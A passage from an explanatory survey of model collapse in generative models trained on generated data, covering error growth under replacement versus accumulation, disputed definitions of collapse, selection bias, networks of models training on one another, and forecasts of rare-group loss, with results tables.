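At each step, the input is the context (all the tokens so far) and the label is the next token. Strict covariate shift can occur. Suppose a company takes the openings of real texts about dogs, has an accurate model continue them at temperature 1, and trains a new model to predict the continuations. The contexts are unrepresentative, but each next token has the right probability given its context. If the company instead prompts the model for texts about dogs and then deletes the prompt, the next-token probabilities change too, because "dog" is now more likely to follow "The".

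Sampling at a low temperature also breaks the condition, because it makes likely next tokens even more likely. A model that learns perfectly from such text will learn the sharpened probabilities, and giving more weight to rare contexts will not correct them. This conditional shift comes with a change in P(x), since contexts that contain unlikely tokens also become rarer. Similarly, when a text-to-image model is trained on another model's output, the prompt is the input and the picture serves as the label, so less varied pictures for the same prompt are a conditional shift.

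### Error that grows with no change in inputs

Repeated training on generated data can harm a model even when the inputs keep all their variety. Ott analyses this in a linear regression. In each round, users send T new inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, the current model answers them with added noise, and the next model trains on those answers alone. The first round's answers follow the true rule.

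Each fit adds an independent error of the same expected size to the errors it inherits. After t rounds the expected excess error on real data is

t · σ² · d / (T − d − 1)

where d is the number of features and σ² the variance of the noise. With 10 features, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the excess error is 0.1 after one round and 10 after a hundred. P(x) never changes, so covariate shift contributes nothing. The label rule itself drifts away from the truth, and a measure of diversity in the inputs would not detect this.

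### Keeping the old data

In all of these calculations except the dog-text example, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues call this "replacing" the data and consider it unrealistic, because earlier data stays on the internet after a model is trained. The alternative is to accumulate data, so that each model trains on the original real examples and everything generated since.

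In Ott's regression, accumulation stops the error from growing without limit. With the same numbers as before, the expected excess error rises from 0.1 after the first round and levels off at about 0.16, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total and its errors affect the fit less. For the Gaussian, the average variance under accumulation settles at sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of the original, or 98% for n = 100. A rare group cannot vanish from the training data while its original examples remain there, though its share can still fall.

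Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed in experiments that accumulating data helps, and later papers proved this for several simple models. The proofs hold even though the share of real data falls towards zero. Other work on collapse instead keeps the share of real data fixed in every round, which *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes as a simple remedy.

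Accumulating data makes the training set larger every round, and training on all of it may become too expensive. Developers can instead train on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error then appears to level off, though they note that nobody had yet proved this.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three define it as a catastrophic rise, any rise, or unlimited growth in the average error on real data. Four define it as a change in the generated distribution in which variance vanishes, whole groups disappear or blend together, rare inputs disappear, or impossible inputs appear. The eighth is a change in how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows. Vanishing variance, lost groups and lost rare inputs reduce diversity, while impossible inputs reduce fidelity.

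Researchers who define collapse differently can disagree about the same result. In one experiment, researchers trained a StyleGAN2 on faces and repeatedly added its output to its training data. Its FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the score had worsened. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, since the score had stopped getting worse.

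The same dispute applies to the regression example. With accumulation, the excess error stays at about 0.16 instead of growing without limit. But after 100 rounds the model has 11,100 training examples, and the same number of real examples would have given an excess error of 0.0009. Accumulation makes the process stable, but it does not make generated data as good as real data. Ott also cites a proof that a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 0.1% of the data is generated, which can happen while the error stays bounded.

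An early version of Shumailov and colleagues' work, from 2023, includes a language-model experiment that is similarly hard to classify. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models produced more text that the first model considered likely, but also some that it would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues count this as collapse only under the definition based on impossible outputs, though a loss of diversity would also be expected to shift output towards likelier text.

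They also question a proof from that early version, which shows that the expected distance between the real Gaussian and the refitted one grows without limit. With the unbiased estimate, the distance grows because the mean takes a random step each round. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the mean is typically one original standard deviation from where it started. Lost variance adds only a bounded amount to the distance. Ott adds that the mean eventually settles in almost every individual chain, because its steps shrink along with the variance.

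Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare kinds of data to disappear when data accumulate, but they do not expect runaway error. They calculate that repeated resampling would reduce a distribution to a single kind of output after a number of rounds proportional to the sample size times the entropy, which could mean trillions of models for internet text. Rare groups, such as one with ten examples, could disappear much sooner, however large the rest of the dataset is.

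### When selection undoes the benefit of accumulation

Developers often filter generated data and keep what looks best. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show that this filtering can cause collapse even if the original data remain. They consider an organization, such as a hospital, that judges generated samples against its own small and unrepresentative set of real ones.

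In one Gaussian model of training on generated data, each round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target and adds them to the accumulated data. The mean provably moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. After t rounds the original data make up only 1/(t + 1) of the total, so the narrower selected batches come to dominate. Without selection, this dilution would do little harm because each new batch would be about as varied as the accumulated data. The variance falls as a power law, t^(−ψ), so its decline slows over time. If ψ were ½, for example, reducing the variance tenfold would take a hundred times as many rounds.

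They also tested selection on a diffusion model over ten rounds. They divided the real images among ten parties so that each had a skewed mix of classes. In each round, the model generated four times as many images as needed, and each selection method chose a quarter of them to add to the pool. The next model trained on a random sample of that pool.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 FID (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 recall | STL-10 recall | Celebrity faces recall |
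|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the average real image | 116 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Covariance matching | 115 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| K-means | 102 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Common reference built from all parties | 85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Combined scores from all parties | 71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Covariance matching did well in the single-round tests of Rezaei and colleagues, but on CIFAR-10 it was no better than random choice when its real reference images were unrepresentative. The two methods in the last rows, which combine information from all ten parties without sharing their images, did best. Ordinary selection helped when the reference images were representative.

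The evidence for lost diversity is mixed. The three ordinary selection methods lowered recall on CIFAR-10 but not on faces or on STL-10, another collection of photographs. Qiao and colleagues also left the first model's training images out of the pool, although their theorem assumes that those images are kept, so the experiment combines biased selection with the loss of the original data.

### Models that train on one another

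On the internet, many models train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. A stable source is anything that never retrains, such as a supply of real data or a frozen model. They define a model as collapsing if its error grows without limit relative to the error it would have with the same amount of real data.

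An exact condition for collapse has been proved for linear regression and extended to a broad class of other models. A model collapses if it retrains without receiving information from any stable source, directly or through other models. Every model that learns from a collapsing model, directly or indirectly, also collapses. All others remain stable if sample sizes do not grow too quickly and each source supplies at least a fixed share of the data.

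Real data therefore don't always protect a model. Suppose three models train only on one another, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if 90% of the fourth model's data are real. Conversely, a model that trains entirely on generated data can remain stable if its teacher learns from stable sources. Adding a single training connection between models can also make a large difference. In one example, a frozen model teaches four others and none collapses. If the frozen model starts retraining on one student's output, all five collapse, including one that also receives real data.

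Collapse may take a long time, and the theorem doesn't specify how long. In linear regression, a model trained on 90% real data inherits about a tenth of the error in its teacher's coefficients, and so about 1% of the teacher's squared error. If the teacher's squared error grows by 0.1 per round, as in Ott's example, the inherited part takes 100 rounds to reach 0.1, about the error the model would have had anyway. The error can build up this way even if the inputs lose no variety, as in that example.

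### Predicting losses from a single generation

Training many generations to see whether a rare group survives takes a lot of compute. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) instead forecast the outcome from separate single-generation experiments and calibrate the forecast with a few short trial chains. Each round of their test uses 128 training examples, some newly drawn from real data and the rest produced by the previous generator.

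The forecast combines two parts over six rounds. The first is the distribution of the number of rare examples in the next training set, which can be calculated exactly from what the current generator produces. The second is how that number affects the generator trained on the set, which the researchers measure by training many generators independently on sets with different counts. They fix the forecast before running any full chains to test it.

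A chain counts as failed if, after six rounds, the core of the rare group has less than half its true share. On two-dimensional data, forecasts of the failure rate were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten generator types. The exception was a diffusion model with a standard DDIM sampler, which adds no fresh noise while generating. Forecasts for this model were off by 16.4 points because outliers built up from round to round, a buildup that single-generation tests could not reveal.

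The researchers also tested the method on a mix of 80% T-shirts and 20% bags from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The core consisted of bags that a classifier scored as at least as bag-like as the median real bag. In some runs they added noise to the internal codes of the generated pictures before reusing them.

| Noise | Real pictures per round (of 128) | Chains that failed | Forecast | Forecast if generators copied training proportions |
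|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| No | 72 | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Yes | 72 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| Yes | 112 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The figures in the last column rest on the raincoat example's assumption that a generator reproduces the proportions in its training set. They were too low every time, by 11 points on average, so these generators lost typical bags faster than chance sampling alone would explain.

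With noise and 72 real pictures per round, typical bags had fallen to 57% of their true share after six rounds, compared with 82% without noise. Counting bags would not have revealed this loss, because the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags. The noise made typical bags less typical, but it also turned some T-shirts into pictures that the classifier took for bags. The image test covers only one pair of classes and very small training sets, so its failure rates may not carry over to large generators.
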